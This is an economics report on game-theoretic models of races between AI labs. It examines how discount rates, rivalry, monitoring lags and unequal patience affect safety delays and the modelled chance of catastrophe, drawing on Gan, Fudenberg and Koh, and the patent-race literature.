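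The formula for the required gain doesn't include the level of danger, so labs demand as much for a month of delay even if better safety work makes the race less dangerous. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research, the racing labs would raise the share they put into other research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the same amount of safety work under a common rule.

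Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised internal safety controls and outside audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, it could make the race safer but wouldn't slow it down.

One lab acting alone would reduce the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If a single lab cut its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

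Gan finds that open publication could achieve as much as the rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would advance all of them, and none could get ahead. Each would then require a safety gain of only r to delay by a month. Real releases fall short of this because labs publish late and keep some findings private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals.

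### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The contest effect makes up 94 percent of the difference between the safety gain racing labs require and the gain they would require under a common rule. This figure is weak evidence about real labs because Gan chose k to match the assumed racing speed. The contest effect therefore includes any part of the required gain that discounting and the hazard externality couldn't explain.

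Gan also calculates how much the chance of catastrophe would fall if the contest disappeared, and the result depends on the order of the steps. The table gives the four cases. The 37 months are calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and Gan reports the other figures directly.

| Case | Required gain a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
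| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest from the race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. But if each lab already counted all the hazard that its own research adds, the chance would already be down to 33 percent, and removing the contest would account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average over the two orders in which these changes can be made is 65 percent.

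The order matters because the hazard externality amplifies the contest's effect on the required gain. A lab that counts only a third of the benefit of waiting needs that benefit to be three times as large to offset any private loss, including worse odds of winning. Of the 7.5 points the contest adds to the required gain, 2.5 offset the lab's own loss, and the other 5 are needed only because the lab ignores its rivals' benefit. A policy that made labs count that benefit would therefore weaken the contest effect too, even if the prize stayed the same.

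The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the calculation with 25 percent, Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

In the 25 percent case, a month of delay at racing speed removes less danger, so V is 1.7 percent. Gan again assumes that the labs race at that speed, so their required gain must also be 1.7 percent, which a much weaker contest can explain. A common rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest accounts for 69 percent of that reduction if done before correcting the hazard externality and 20 percent if done after. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality accounts for the larger part here.

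If the full-speed danger is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality would push labs in the model beyond the 50 percent research share even without a contest.

### The race at company discount rates

All these results use a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which Gan assumed. Gan's companion paper on computing power lists the same rate among the policy settings, where it discounts the services that a regulator wants to preserve for customers. Such a low rate suits a regulator better than a company, which has to satisfy its investors. Gormsen and Huber found an average hurdle rate of 15.7 percent and an average cost of capital of 8.4 percent.

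In the appendix, Gan varies the danger, the length of the takeoff period, the number of labs and several other inputs, but reports no results for a different discount rate. The figures below are this report's own, calculated by solving Gan's equations with other discount rates. If racing labs still put half their computing power into research, as Gan assumes, the required gain stays at 8.25 percent a month, and the contest accounts for whatever part of it discounting and the hazard externality don't.

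| Discount rate a year | Own discounting | Hazard externality | Contest effect needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.25 points | 0.50 points | 7.50 points |
| 8.4% | 0.70 points | 1.40 points | 6.15 points |
| 15% | 1.25 points | 2.50 points | 4.50 points |
| 33% | 2.75 points | 5.50 points | none |

At a discount rate of 15 percent, discounting and the hazard externality together account for 3.75 points, or nearly half of the required gain. Competition between the labs must still account for the rest, but a one-year lead only has to multiply a lab's odds of winning by 1.7 instead of 2.5. At a rate of about 33 percent, the labs would race just as fast even if a lead did not improve their odds.

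The discount rate also changes how much labs would slow down without the contest. At 3 percent they would take 55 months, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, but at 15 percent they would take only about 32 months, with a 42 percent chance. Even under a common rule they would take about 48 months, with a 17 percent chance. Removing the contest would then account for about 57 percent of the reduction in danger if it came first and 27 percent if it came second. The average is 42 percent, compared with 65 percent in Gan's version.

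Patient funding could slow the race considerably if every lab had it. Suppose all three labs are funded by investors who require a 15 percent return, and the strength of the contest is set to the weaker value that fits this rate. If investors content with 3 percent replaced them all, the required safety gain would fall from 8.25 to 5.25 percent a month. The takeoff period would lengthen from 18 to about 27 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 55 percent. If the labs already discount at 3 percent, as Gan assumes, even investors who required no return would lower the required gain only to 7.5 percent.

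In the lower-danger case, a discount rate of about 7 percent, which is below the average cost of capital, is enough to explain the race without any contest. Labs that discount at 8.4 percent would race this fast without a contest if the danger at full speed is below about 30 percent. With a discount rate of 15 percent, that threshold rises to about 47 percent. In this model, at least, an observer who thinks AI takeover is unlikely therefore has less reason to blame the race on rivalry.

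One could also hold the strength of Gan's contest fixed and let the labs' speed change. With k at 0.075 and a discount rate of 15 percent, the required gain would be 11.25 percent a month. The labs would put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows, and finish in 14.6 months with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. Real labs don't devote that much to research, so if they discount at 15 percent, either the contest is weaker than Gan assumes or something outside the model restrains them.

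Fifteen percent may be too high, because hurdle rates include additions for overhead, scarce staff and risk. Gan's formula already includes the chance of losing the prize, so using a hurdle rate could count that risk twice. The cost of capital is probably the better choice for a large technology company. At 8.4 percent, discounting and the hazard externality account for about a quarter of the required gain. A young lab whose investors demand 30 percent would be close to the rate at which the contest is no longer needed to explain that gain.

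Gan also holds the value of the prize constant. If that value grew while the labs waited, the growth would offset part of the discount rate, as it does for a developer without rivals.

### Missing sales and constant speed

Sales before the end of the race don't count in the labs' payoff, so computing power for research is free to them, although in reality they could use it to serve paying customers. As a result, a higher discount rate can only make labs hurry in the recalculation.

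If sales counted, impatience would also give labs a reason to do less research, since they give up revenue now to pursue a prize later. A prize 18 months away is worth about 4 percent less than the same prize today at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and about 20 percent less at 15 percent. An impatient lab might prefer to sell more of its computing power and reach the prize later. The net effect is uncertain, because better models also increase sales, which gives labs a reason to keep up their research. But the recalculation probably overstates how much a high discount rate speeds up the race.

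Gan also fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety research. If labs could choose it, they would move computing power from customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead let firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they shift more resources to speed. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Competition can therefore reduce safety work as well as the time available for it, an effect that Gan's results leave out.

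Finally, each lab has to keep the same research share throughout. Three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability gains, which a racing lab covers in about the last three months. A real lab could race through the early stages and slow down there. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable then, because the danger is higher and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's model, however, knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, which is a reason to do some of the waiting earlier.

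A lab that refuses to slow down throughout the whole period might still accept a well-timed month of delay if it removed more danger than a month spread over that period. A short delay before the most dangerous step could therefore be easier to get than one would expect from the 8.3 percent figure. Constant shares also prevent the labs from responding to one another, so a lab can't slow down when it sees a rival do so, or speed up again if the rival breaks its word.

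## Whether patience helps rivals hold back

Unlike the labs in Gan's race, real developers can respond to one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the January 2026 World Economic Forum. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and said "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get.

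An agreement that nobody can enforce may still hold if each firm expects a worse race after breaking it. Suppose two firms have agreed to go slowly. One of them could speed up and gain G at once, but its rival would then race too, and the firm would lose L in every later year. With the first loss a year away, the firm keeps its word if

L / r ≥ G

At a discount rate of 10 percent, losing $1 billion a year is as bad as losing $10 billion today, so the firm would turn down any smaller gain from cheating. At 30 percent, a gain of $3.4 billion would be enough to tempt it.

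Economists usually study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each of two players does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. In an example in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a player who cheats gains 7 points in that round. Under a threat called a grim trigger, the other player then never cooperates again, and the cheater loses 13 points in every later round. The threat deters cheating if the discount factor is at least 7/20, or 0.35.

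How soon rivals notice cheating can matter as much as how patient they are. If a round lasts a year, firms can hold back at discount rates of up to 186 percent, so almost any company would be patient enough. But if a firm could cheat for four years before its rival reacted, a round would in effect last four years, and the limit would fall to 30 percent.

### Racing and pacing behind a safety threshold

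The prisoner's dilemma repeats unchanged, whereas in a technology race the firms' positions shift and a disaster can end everything. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers both complications. Its two firms can race ahead of safety research or pace themselves to it. A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time, and the safety threshold, the level that safety research can support, rises at a slower speed g. A firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate

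e^(αA − βB)

Here α is how fast the firm's profits grow when it develops at full speed, and β is how much a rival developing at full speed reduces that growth. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when both race.

The hazard may rise as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. Even if development stops, existing systems stay dangerous until safety research catches up with them.

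Fudenberg and Koh first consider firms that respond only to current positions. Under the racing strategy, both firms always develop at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are both at the threshold advance at its pace. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to wait. Each pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by changing its own strategy.

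The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as unattractive as the actual (possibly rising) hazard does. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between these two values, both are equilibria.

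The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing instead of pacing. If the danger is smaller than that, each firm can do better by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff is what a leader gives up if it slows to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing. It is higher than the lower cutoff because the rival's development keeps eroding the leader's profits. If the danger exceeds the upper cutoff, the leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

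Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples use α = 2 and β = 1, with an arbitrary unit of time. If one unit is ten years, a firm's own development adds 20 percent a year to its profits, and its rival's development takes away 10 percent a year. With g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent a year.

One of the examples, with a discount rate of 30 percent and an effective hazard of 9 percent, falls between the cutoffs. Two firms level at the threshold would each be worth 16 percent more if both paced than if both raced. But a firm with a small lead loses 1.5 percent of its value if it waits, rather than races on, against a rival that will race regardless. Both firms want the safer outcome, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. In this range, public statements by the heads of AI companies that they would pause if others did could be useful, because each firm's best choice depends on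 what it expects the other to do.

### When a higher discount rate rules out pacing

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. As a multiple of current profits, racing forever from the threshold is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) and pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Racing is worth more when λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β). The discount rate r cancels out because both the faster growth and the danger begin immediately and continue at a constant rate. It also cancels out of the upper cutoff. In the example, the two cutoffs correspond to a 39 and a 63 percent chance of disaster over ten years of racing, however impatient the firms are.

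If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the discount rate does matter. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a higher rate lowers the effective hazard, so the technology must be more dangerous before firms will pace. Racing brings faster growth from the first day, but most of its danger comes years later, and an impatient firm gives little weight to harm that far off.

They work out the case in which the hazard is κ times the distance, where κ is called the slope. Racing from the threshold is then worth

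R = ∫ e^(−(r − α + β)t − κ(1 − g)t²/2) dt

with the integral running from now to forever. The lower cutoff is the slope at which R equals 1/(r − g(α − β)), and the upper cutoff is the slope at which R equals 1/(r + β − gα). Solving these equations for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 gives the results below. The percentages are the chance of disaster if both firms race for ten years from the threshold, at the slope shown.

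| Discount rate a year | r in the model | Pacing is possible from | Racing is possible up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 10% | 1 | slope 0.8 (18%) | slope 3.1 (54%) |
| 15% | 1.5 | slope 1.3 (28%) | slope 4.3 (66%) |
| 30% | 3 | slope 2.9 (52%) | slope 7.5 (84%) |
| 60% | 6 | slope 5.9 (77%) | slope 13.6 (97%) |

Doubling r from 3 to 6 roughly doubles both cutoffs. If a technology has a 70 percent chance of disaster over ten years of racing, firms with a discount rate of 15 percent would not both race forever in equilibrium. At a rate of 30 percent they might race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other, and at 60 percent they could not sustain pacing. The chance of disaster is only about 1 percent in the first year of that race, but the hazard reaches 24 percent a year by the tenth year.

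If the ten-year chance of disaster is below 18 percent, no pair of firms that the model allows would keep pacing, however patient they are, because the extra growth from racing is worth more to them than the added safety. The firms count only their own profits, so society might still want them to pace at a much lower risk.

The discount rate matters only relative to how fast profits grow. If profits grew five times as fast, the same slopes would apply at discount rates five times as high, and the same chances of disaster would build up in two years instead of ten. A company with an ordinary cost of capital in a fast-growing industry therefore counts as patient in the model. But the discount rate r has to be larger than α − β, or racing without any danger would have infinite value, so the model can't describe firms with ordinary discount rates whose profits triple every year forever.

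Pacing also requires safety research to be close behind development. If the leading firm is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can develop, racing remains an equilibrium over a range of slopes.

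### Threats and taking turns

Firms could also respond to what a rival did in the past. Two firms might pace until one stops, then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this strategy, called a grim trigger, can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer pacing to racing. The condition is the same as before because each firm sees the other's speed immediately, so a cheater gets no head start.

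To show that firms will race in every equilibrium, including those with elaborate threats, Fudenberg and Koh need the effective hazard to be below the lower cutoff and also

r + effective hazard > (α² + β²) / (α − β)

In the example, the right side is 50 percent a year. The effective hazard can contribute at most 5 percentage points toward that, so the condition never holds at a discount rate of 30 percent and always holds at 60 percent.

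The extra condition deals with unequal arrangements. If one firm races and the other stays where it is, their combined profits are lower at first than if both raced, but with these growth rates they are higher after about five years. Patient firms might find a way to share that gain, so low danger alone doesn't prove that both will race. Impatient firms care too little about profits that far off for this gain to matter. When the condition fails, this argument can't rule out that firms will hold back, but it doesn't show that they will.

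Patience can even support a more dangerous kind of cooperation. Suppose the hazard is constant and lies between the two cutoffs. If r plus the hazard is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than by pacing. In the example, a hazard of 6 percent and a discount rate of 12 percent would meet that condition. Each firm lets the other go ahead because it expects its own turn later, and only a patient firm finds that turn worth waiting for. A low discount rate therefore helps rivals cooperate, but they may cooperate to raise profits rather than to avoid danger.

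### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and affects neither profits nor danger. A firm that stops holding back can now race for the whole lag before its rival reacts, and it keeps the lead it gains.

With a lag, the discount rate matters even if the hazard is constant. At a hazard of 6 percent a year, just above the lower cutoff in the example, their condition implies that the longest lag pacing can survive is just over two years at a discount rate of 15 percent, ten and a half months at 30 percent and under five months at 60 percent. Impatient firms would have to watch each other much more closely, because the cheater profits from its lead early and most of the danger from the race it starts comes later.

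Pacing survives any lag when patience is above the upper cutoff, and no amount of openness can sustain it when patience is below the lower one. Between the two, a shorter lag can make pacing sustainable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by working inside a company and reporting its progress before release. Better monitoring would help firms whose investors will not accept a lower return, and it could probably be arranged sooner than cheaper capital.

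### Two models in which the rate cancels out

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and the danger comes only from developing the technology, not from using it. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built and face no further risk. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the leading firm will go no further than the point where

growth of its own profits = hazard

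with the rival level with it. Nor will it stop before the point where the same condition holds for a firm whose rival never left the starting line. Neither limit depends on the discount rate. Developing for another moment raises all future profits by a certain percentage and puts all of them at risk, so a firm that cares little about the future gives less weight to the gain and the danger alike.

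In one example, each firm competes for a share of a market that grows by 30 percent for each unit of the firm's own progress, while the hazard starts at 20 percent and rises with progress. If the firms' shares were fixed, both would stop after 1.0 units of time. If a firm's progress also increases its share, the frontier ends up between 1.9 and 3.5 units. The discount rate can affect where between those limits the firms stop, because a firm that stops first loses market share while its rival catches up or moves ahead.

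The rate has a larger effect when firms learn late that a rival has stopped. Suppose the hazard is constant and higher than α. Racing forever is then an equilibrium if the average delay before the news arrives is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (rα)

With a hazard of 100 percent a year, α at 50 percent and β at 25 percent, the limit is 15 years at a discount rate of 10 percent and 5 years at 30 percent. These delays are long because the danger in the example is extreme. Halving the discount rate doubles the delay that firms can tolerate, whatever the danger. A firm that stops first loses ground at once and gains only after its rival has noticed and stopped too.

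Patience matters once firms are unsure about each other, even though it at first seems irrelevant in this model, because the discount rate affects how much a firm has to trust its rival. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be an irrational type that never stops, and the news takes two years on average. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, stopping first is better than racing forever if the firm thinks its rival is at least 17 percent likely to be rational. At a discount rate of 30 percent, that threshold rises to 47 percent. The rate also affects their limit on how far firms go past the safe stopping point when news is fast but not immediate.

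Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger claim. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any cognitive task a person can. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. With probability π it is safe, and the player that deployed it gets all of its value except a share S, which goes to the other player. If it is unsafe, both suffer the loss D. Their expected payoffs are

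leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player wants to deploy first if leading pays more than following. The expected loss from a disaster is the same for leader and follower, so it doesn't affect this choice, and players rush to deploy once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). If deployment costs $100 billion (I), the chance that the system is safe is 80 percent (π) and the follower gets a tenth of the value (S), the threshold is $156 billion, whether a disaster would cost each player $1 trillion or $100 trillion. If it would cost $1 trillion, the leader expects to lose money unless V is at least $417 billion. When V is between $156 billion and $417 billion, players deploy even though they expect a loss, a range Tan calls the "suicide region".

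Tan writes that the expected disaster cancels at any discount rate. This is correct in the model, because both payoffs come at the same moment, so there is no delay to discount. But the follower's payoff depends on the assumption that the rival would deploy at once, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would also wait, or if another year of research would make its system safer, the expected disaster would differ between the two choices and no longer cancel. A player's discount rate would then affect how much it values the later, safer outcome.

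The rate also remains in Tan's model as part of the assumed growth rate of V, so it can affect when V reaches the threshold. Tan leaves for later research the best deployment date and the value of being able to wait. Patience would matter most for those questions, so the result is little evidence of whether a patient developer would accept a month of testing. It applies to a player who is certain that its rival is about to deploy and cannot be stopped.

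Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race has begun. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of moving first. The difference supports making agreements early, while each player can still influence what the other does.

### Races without a discount rate

Some well-known race models do not include patience. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes one of them, *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each of several teams has a certain capability and chooses once how much speed to give up for safety. The team with the best combination of capability and speed wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

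Each team makes a single choice, so it can't trade present gains against later ones, and rivals can't respond to it. The teams cut safety because of enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins and has no reason to take risks to get ahead. In this model, better relations between the teams would affect how much safety they cut, but lower financing costs would not.

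*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that runs over many rounds, but it doesn't discount later ones. Firms earn a small benefit in each round and compete for a large prize at the end. An unsafe firm moves faster, by a factor of s, and saves the cost of safety, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Firms tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

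The number of rounds has much of the effect that patience has in other models. In one example, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit in each round is 4. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and outweighs everything else. When s is 1.5, unsafe development then spreads unless the chance of a setback is above 78 percent, even though firms would be better off if all were safe whenever that chance is above 33 percent. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. Safe firms then do best, along with firms that start safe and then copy their rival, unless setbacks and the detection of unsafe work are both unlikely.

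The copying strategy is the kind of threat that makes restraint possible in a repeated game. It fails in a short race because a firm that is safe for even one round falls permanently behind an unsafe rival and loses the whole prize, but losing one round hardly matters in a long race.

A long race, however, has a somewhat different effect from patience. It makes the prize small compared with the income earned along the way, which a high discount rate would also do if the prize were years off. Impatience could remove one reason for cutting corners while also making a rival's later retaliation less of a threat, and the model can't show which effect would be larger.

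### How people behave in a race game

There is little direct evidence on how patience affects such choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han (2026) paid people recruited online to play a race game in pairs, and 340 finished. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but might then lose everything. The chance of losing everything rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

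Players chose unsafe development in 64 percent of decisions when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and in 56 percent at both 60 and 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk in a separate task would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

In unplanned analyses, the odds of a player acting unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this depended on what both players had done in the previous round. These findings suggest that people respond to a rival's restraint, as the theory of repeated games requires. But they are less certain than a confirmed prediction, and they can't show that one player's move caused the other's.

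The experiment did not test the effect of patience. Every game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The 80 percent chance of continuing works like a discount factor of 0.8, and it was the same in all three groups. Domingos and Han could have tested patience by giving some groups a higher chance of continuing.

Even then, results from this game might have been misleading. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, so a longer game favors unsafe play. With an average of nine rounds, two players who are always safe do better than two who are always unsafe if the maximum risk is above 13 percent. If the chance of ending were 10 percent instead of 20, the average would be 14 rounds, and the maximum risk would have to be above 18 percent for safe play to do better. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patience favors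 restraint because the danger grows as the race goes on and a disaster ends both firms' profits, but in the experiment a setback hurts only a player who has won or tied.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a follow-up in which AI language models play the same game, with the same rule for when it ends, so it doesn't test patience either.

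## Rivals with different discount rates

The AI race models discussed so far use one discount rate for every developer, or none. Gan uses 3 percent a year for all three labs, Fudenberg and Koh assume "a common discount rate", and Domingos and Han use a single discount factor for both players. Nobody seems to have published an AI race model with unequal rates. Real developers are unlikely to be equally patient, since a profitable technology company may discount at 10 percent while a young lab's investors demand 30 percent. Economists have studied unequal patience in patent races, repeated games and bargaining, and their results help answer whether the most impatient developer determines how fast the others move.

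### When impatience slows a race

An impatient developer hurries to finish a product that is nearly ready, but invests less in reaching a distant prize because the prize is worth less to it. Both effects appear in a patent-race model, in which the first firm to make a discovery wins a prize and the others get nothing.

In the race that Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, describes, each firm spends a sum x once, at the start. The money buys it a constant chance per year, h, of making the discovery. If its rivals' chances add up to a, and the prize is worth P on the day of the discovery, the firm's expected profit in present value is

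P × h / (h + a + r) − x

The discount rate r enters this formula in the same way as a rival's chance of success, because both reduce the expected value of a prize the firm hasn't won yet. Each extra unit of h is worth P(a + r)/(h + a + r)² to the firm. A higher discount rate raises that value if h is greater than a + r and lowers it if h is smaller.

Impatience can make a firm without rivals spend more or less on speed. If the firm didn't discount at all, it would have no reason to pay for speed, because it would eventually get the whole prize. A little impatience gives it a reason to spend. But once it expects to wait longer than 1/r years, where r is its discount rate (ten years at 10 percent), more impatience mainly shrinks the present value of the prize, and the firm spends less.

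Suppose h rises with the square root of spending, as research speed does in Gan's model, and rates are compounded continuously. A lone firm that expects its discovery in six months when its discount rate is 10 percent would spend nearly twice as much if the rate were 30 percent. If it instead expected the discovery in 20 years at 10 percent, the same rise in the rate would make it spend about 60 percent less.

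When the rival is equally good, a is as large as h, so a higher discount rate always reduces spending. Both firms already hurry because they fear losing, and impatience adds little to that. The table shows how much less each of two equal firms spends when both firms' discount rates rise from 10 to 30 percent.

| Expected wait for the first discovery, at 10% | Prize is a fixed sum | Prize is a lasting stream of profits |
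|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.5% less | 68% less |
| Five years | 35% less | 87% less |

In the first column, only the wait for the prize matters, and the five-year race lasts 6.2 years on average. In the second column, the prize also shrinks to a third, because a constant stream of profits is worth its yearly amount divided by the discount rate. Leading the AI market for a few weeks is closer to winning a fixed sum, while a lasting hold on it is closer to a stream of profits.

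The timing of the spending also matters. In a 1980 version by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. If the prize is a fixed sum, more impatient firms spend faster, because they value their place in a continuing race less and are more eager to end it. In the five-year race, raising the rate from 10 to 30 percent increases yearly spending by about 21 percent. If the prize is a lasting stream of profits, the same rate increase cuts yearly spending by 84 percent.

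A modeler can therefore change the result by choosing what to discount. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, found that some results of a more elaborate race model by Jennifer Reinganum depended on players discounting their costs but not the prize. When both were discounted and the time horizon was long, her model gave the same equilibrium as a special case of Lee and Wilde's.

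AI developers commit much of their spending on computing years ahead, as Loury's firms do, and most of what they hope to win is future profit. A higher cost of capital should therefore make them order fewer chips and slow the early part of a race. A rise in that cost from 10 to 12 percent would cut spending in the five-year race by 4 percent if the prize is a fixed sum, and by about 22 percent if it is a lasting stream of profit.

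The same rise has a different effect on a developer that has already signed its contracts and has a model almost ready. It can't recover that spending, and each month of testing now costs it more. A rise in the cost of capital could therefore delay dangerous AI by years if it came early, but would only add to the pressure to shorten safety testing if it came in the last few months.

People may discount a contested prize less heavily than these models assume. Deck and Jahedi (2015), in *Time Discounting in Strategic Contests*, ran a laboratory contest in which players invested to win a prize, and varied when the winner would be paid. They found no evidence that players significantly discounted later prizes, although people did favor immediate payment in a separate task without a rival. Competition may have distracted players from the payment date. The result probably applies more to founders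 than to large companies, because a finance department that puts every project through the same discounting formula is less likely to overlook the date.

### How patience helps decide who wins

Suppose one firm in Loury's race discounts at 10 percent and its rival at 30 percent, with everything else as in the five-year race. The patient firm spends more and wins 57 percent of the time if the prize is a fixed sum, or 77 percent if it is a lasting stream of profits. In the six-month race for a fixed sum, the odds are almost exactly even.

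Nobody can be ahead in such a race, however. Vickers points out that a firm's chance of success in these models depends only on its spending, so a firm that has worked for years without success is no closer than one that has just begun. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), by contrast, two players each start at some distance from a finishing line. *On Games of Perfect Information* (Carmona, 2003) sets out the rules. The players take turns spending money, and the more a player spends on its turn, the further it moves. The first across the line gets the prize. Each player has its own valuation of the prize and its own discount factor.

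Harris and Vickers find that one player usually gives up and the winner behaves as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner's behavior only at the very start, if at all. Vickers explains the reasoning with a running race in which running hurts, and hurts more at higher speed. A runner who is far behind expects the leader to answer any burst of effort, so the effort would be wasted. The leader can then proceed at its own pace. The leader's ability to respond keeps the rival out, but only if the leader would gain by responding.

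Discount rates matter because they determine how far from the line a player still finds it worthwhile to run. A simpler race with a fixed speed shows this. Let the prize be $100 billion and the cost of staying in $10 billion a year. Even without a rival, a lab would then start only if it were closer to the finish than

ln(1 + 10r) / r years

The 10 is the prize divided by the yearly cost. The limit is 6.9 years at a discount rate of 10 percent and 4.6 years at 30 percent. If the patient lab is six years from the finish and the impatient lab is five, the impatient lab is ahead but won't start, because it would spend $26 billion in present value to win a prize worth $22 billion. The patient lab then has no competitor and expects a profit of about $10 billion. Two years from the finish, both labs would want to continue despite their different rates.

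In Harris and Vickers' own model, players can also speed up, so each has to consider how much the other would pay to outpace it. A player can make up for a high discount rate with a shorter distance to the finish, a more valuable prize or more efficient research.

A rival that gives up early is good for safety. The remaining lab could test for as long as a developer without rivals would, and its required safety gain would fall to its own discount rate. But Harris and Vickers assume that luck plays no part and that each player knows everything about the other, and the result weakens without those assumptions. In their later paper, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), research progress is random. The leader still makes more effort than the follower, but both try harder as the gap narrows.

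*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* adds that a small lead drives the follower out only if the follower can't jump ahead. AI developers jump ahead of one another, as the maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro did in October 2026. A patient lab therefore can't count on an impatient rival to drop out once both are close to the goal.

### Whether the most impatient lab sets the pace

Gan's model of three racing labs can show what happens if nobody drops out. The following extension, which isn't in Gan's paper, keeps Gan's payoff for each lab but gives each lab its own discount rate.

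A month's delay costs lab n its own monthly discount rate, r_n. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning, p, by k × p(1 − p), so the expected payoff, P × p + B, falls by the prize, P, times that amount. With k, V, N and B as before, the lab stops slowing down where

V = N × [r_n + k × P × p(1 − p) / (P × p + B)]

For three equally placed labs, the loss from worse odds stays at 2.5 percent a month, and only the discounting differs.

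| Lab's discount rate a year | Lost to discounting in a month | Lost to worse odds | Required safety gain a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 1.25% | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| 40% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 17.5% |

Suppose one lab discounts at 15 percent and the other two at 3 percent. For the impatient lab, no month of delay reduces the danger enough to justify waiting. It therefore races at the model's top speed and finishes in 14.6 months, and it would do the same at a rate of 40 percent.

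The patient labs hardly react. Their required gain stays at about 8.2 percent and they still put about half of their computing power into research, even though their chances of winning fall from 33 to 30 percent. The impatient lab's speed accounts for the entire rise in the chance of catastrophe, from 75 to 77 percent.

The structure of the contest keeps the patient labs from speeding up. A lab gains the most from an extra month when the race is close. Gan assumes a prize three times the stake, which puts that point at exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, so falling a little behind gives each lab slightly less reason to save time. If the prize were larger, falling behind would make the patient labs speed up a little.

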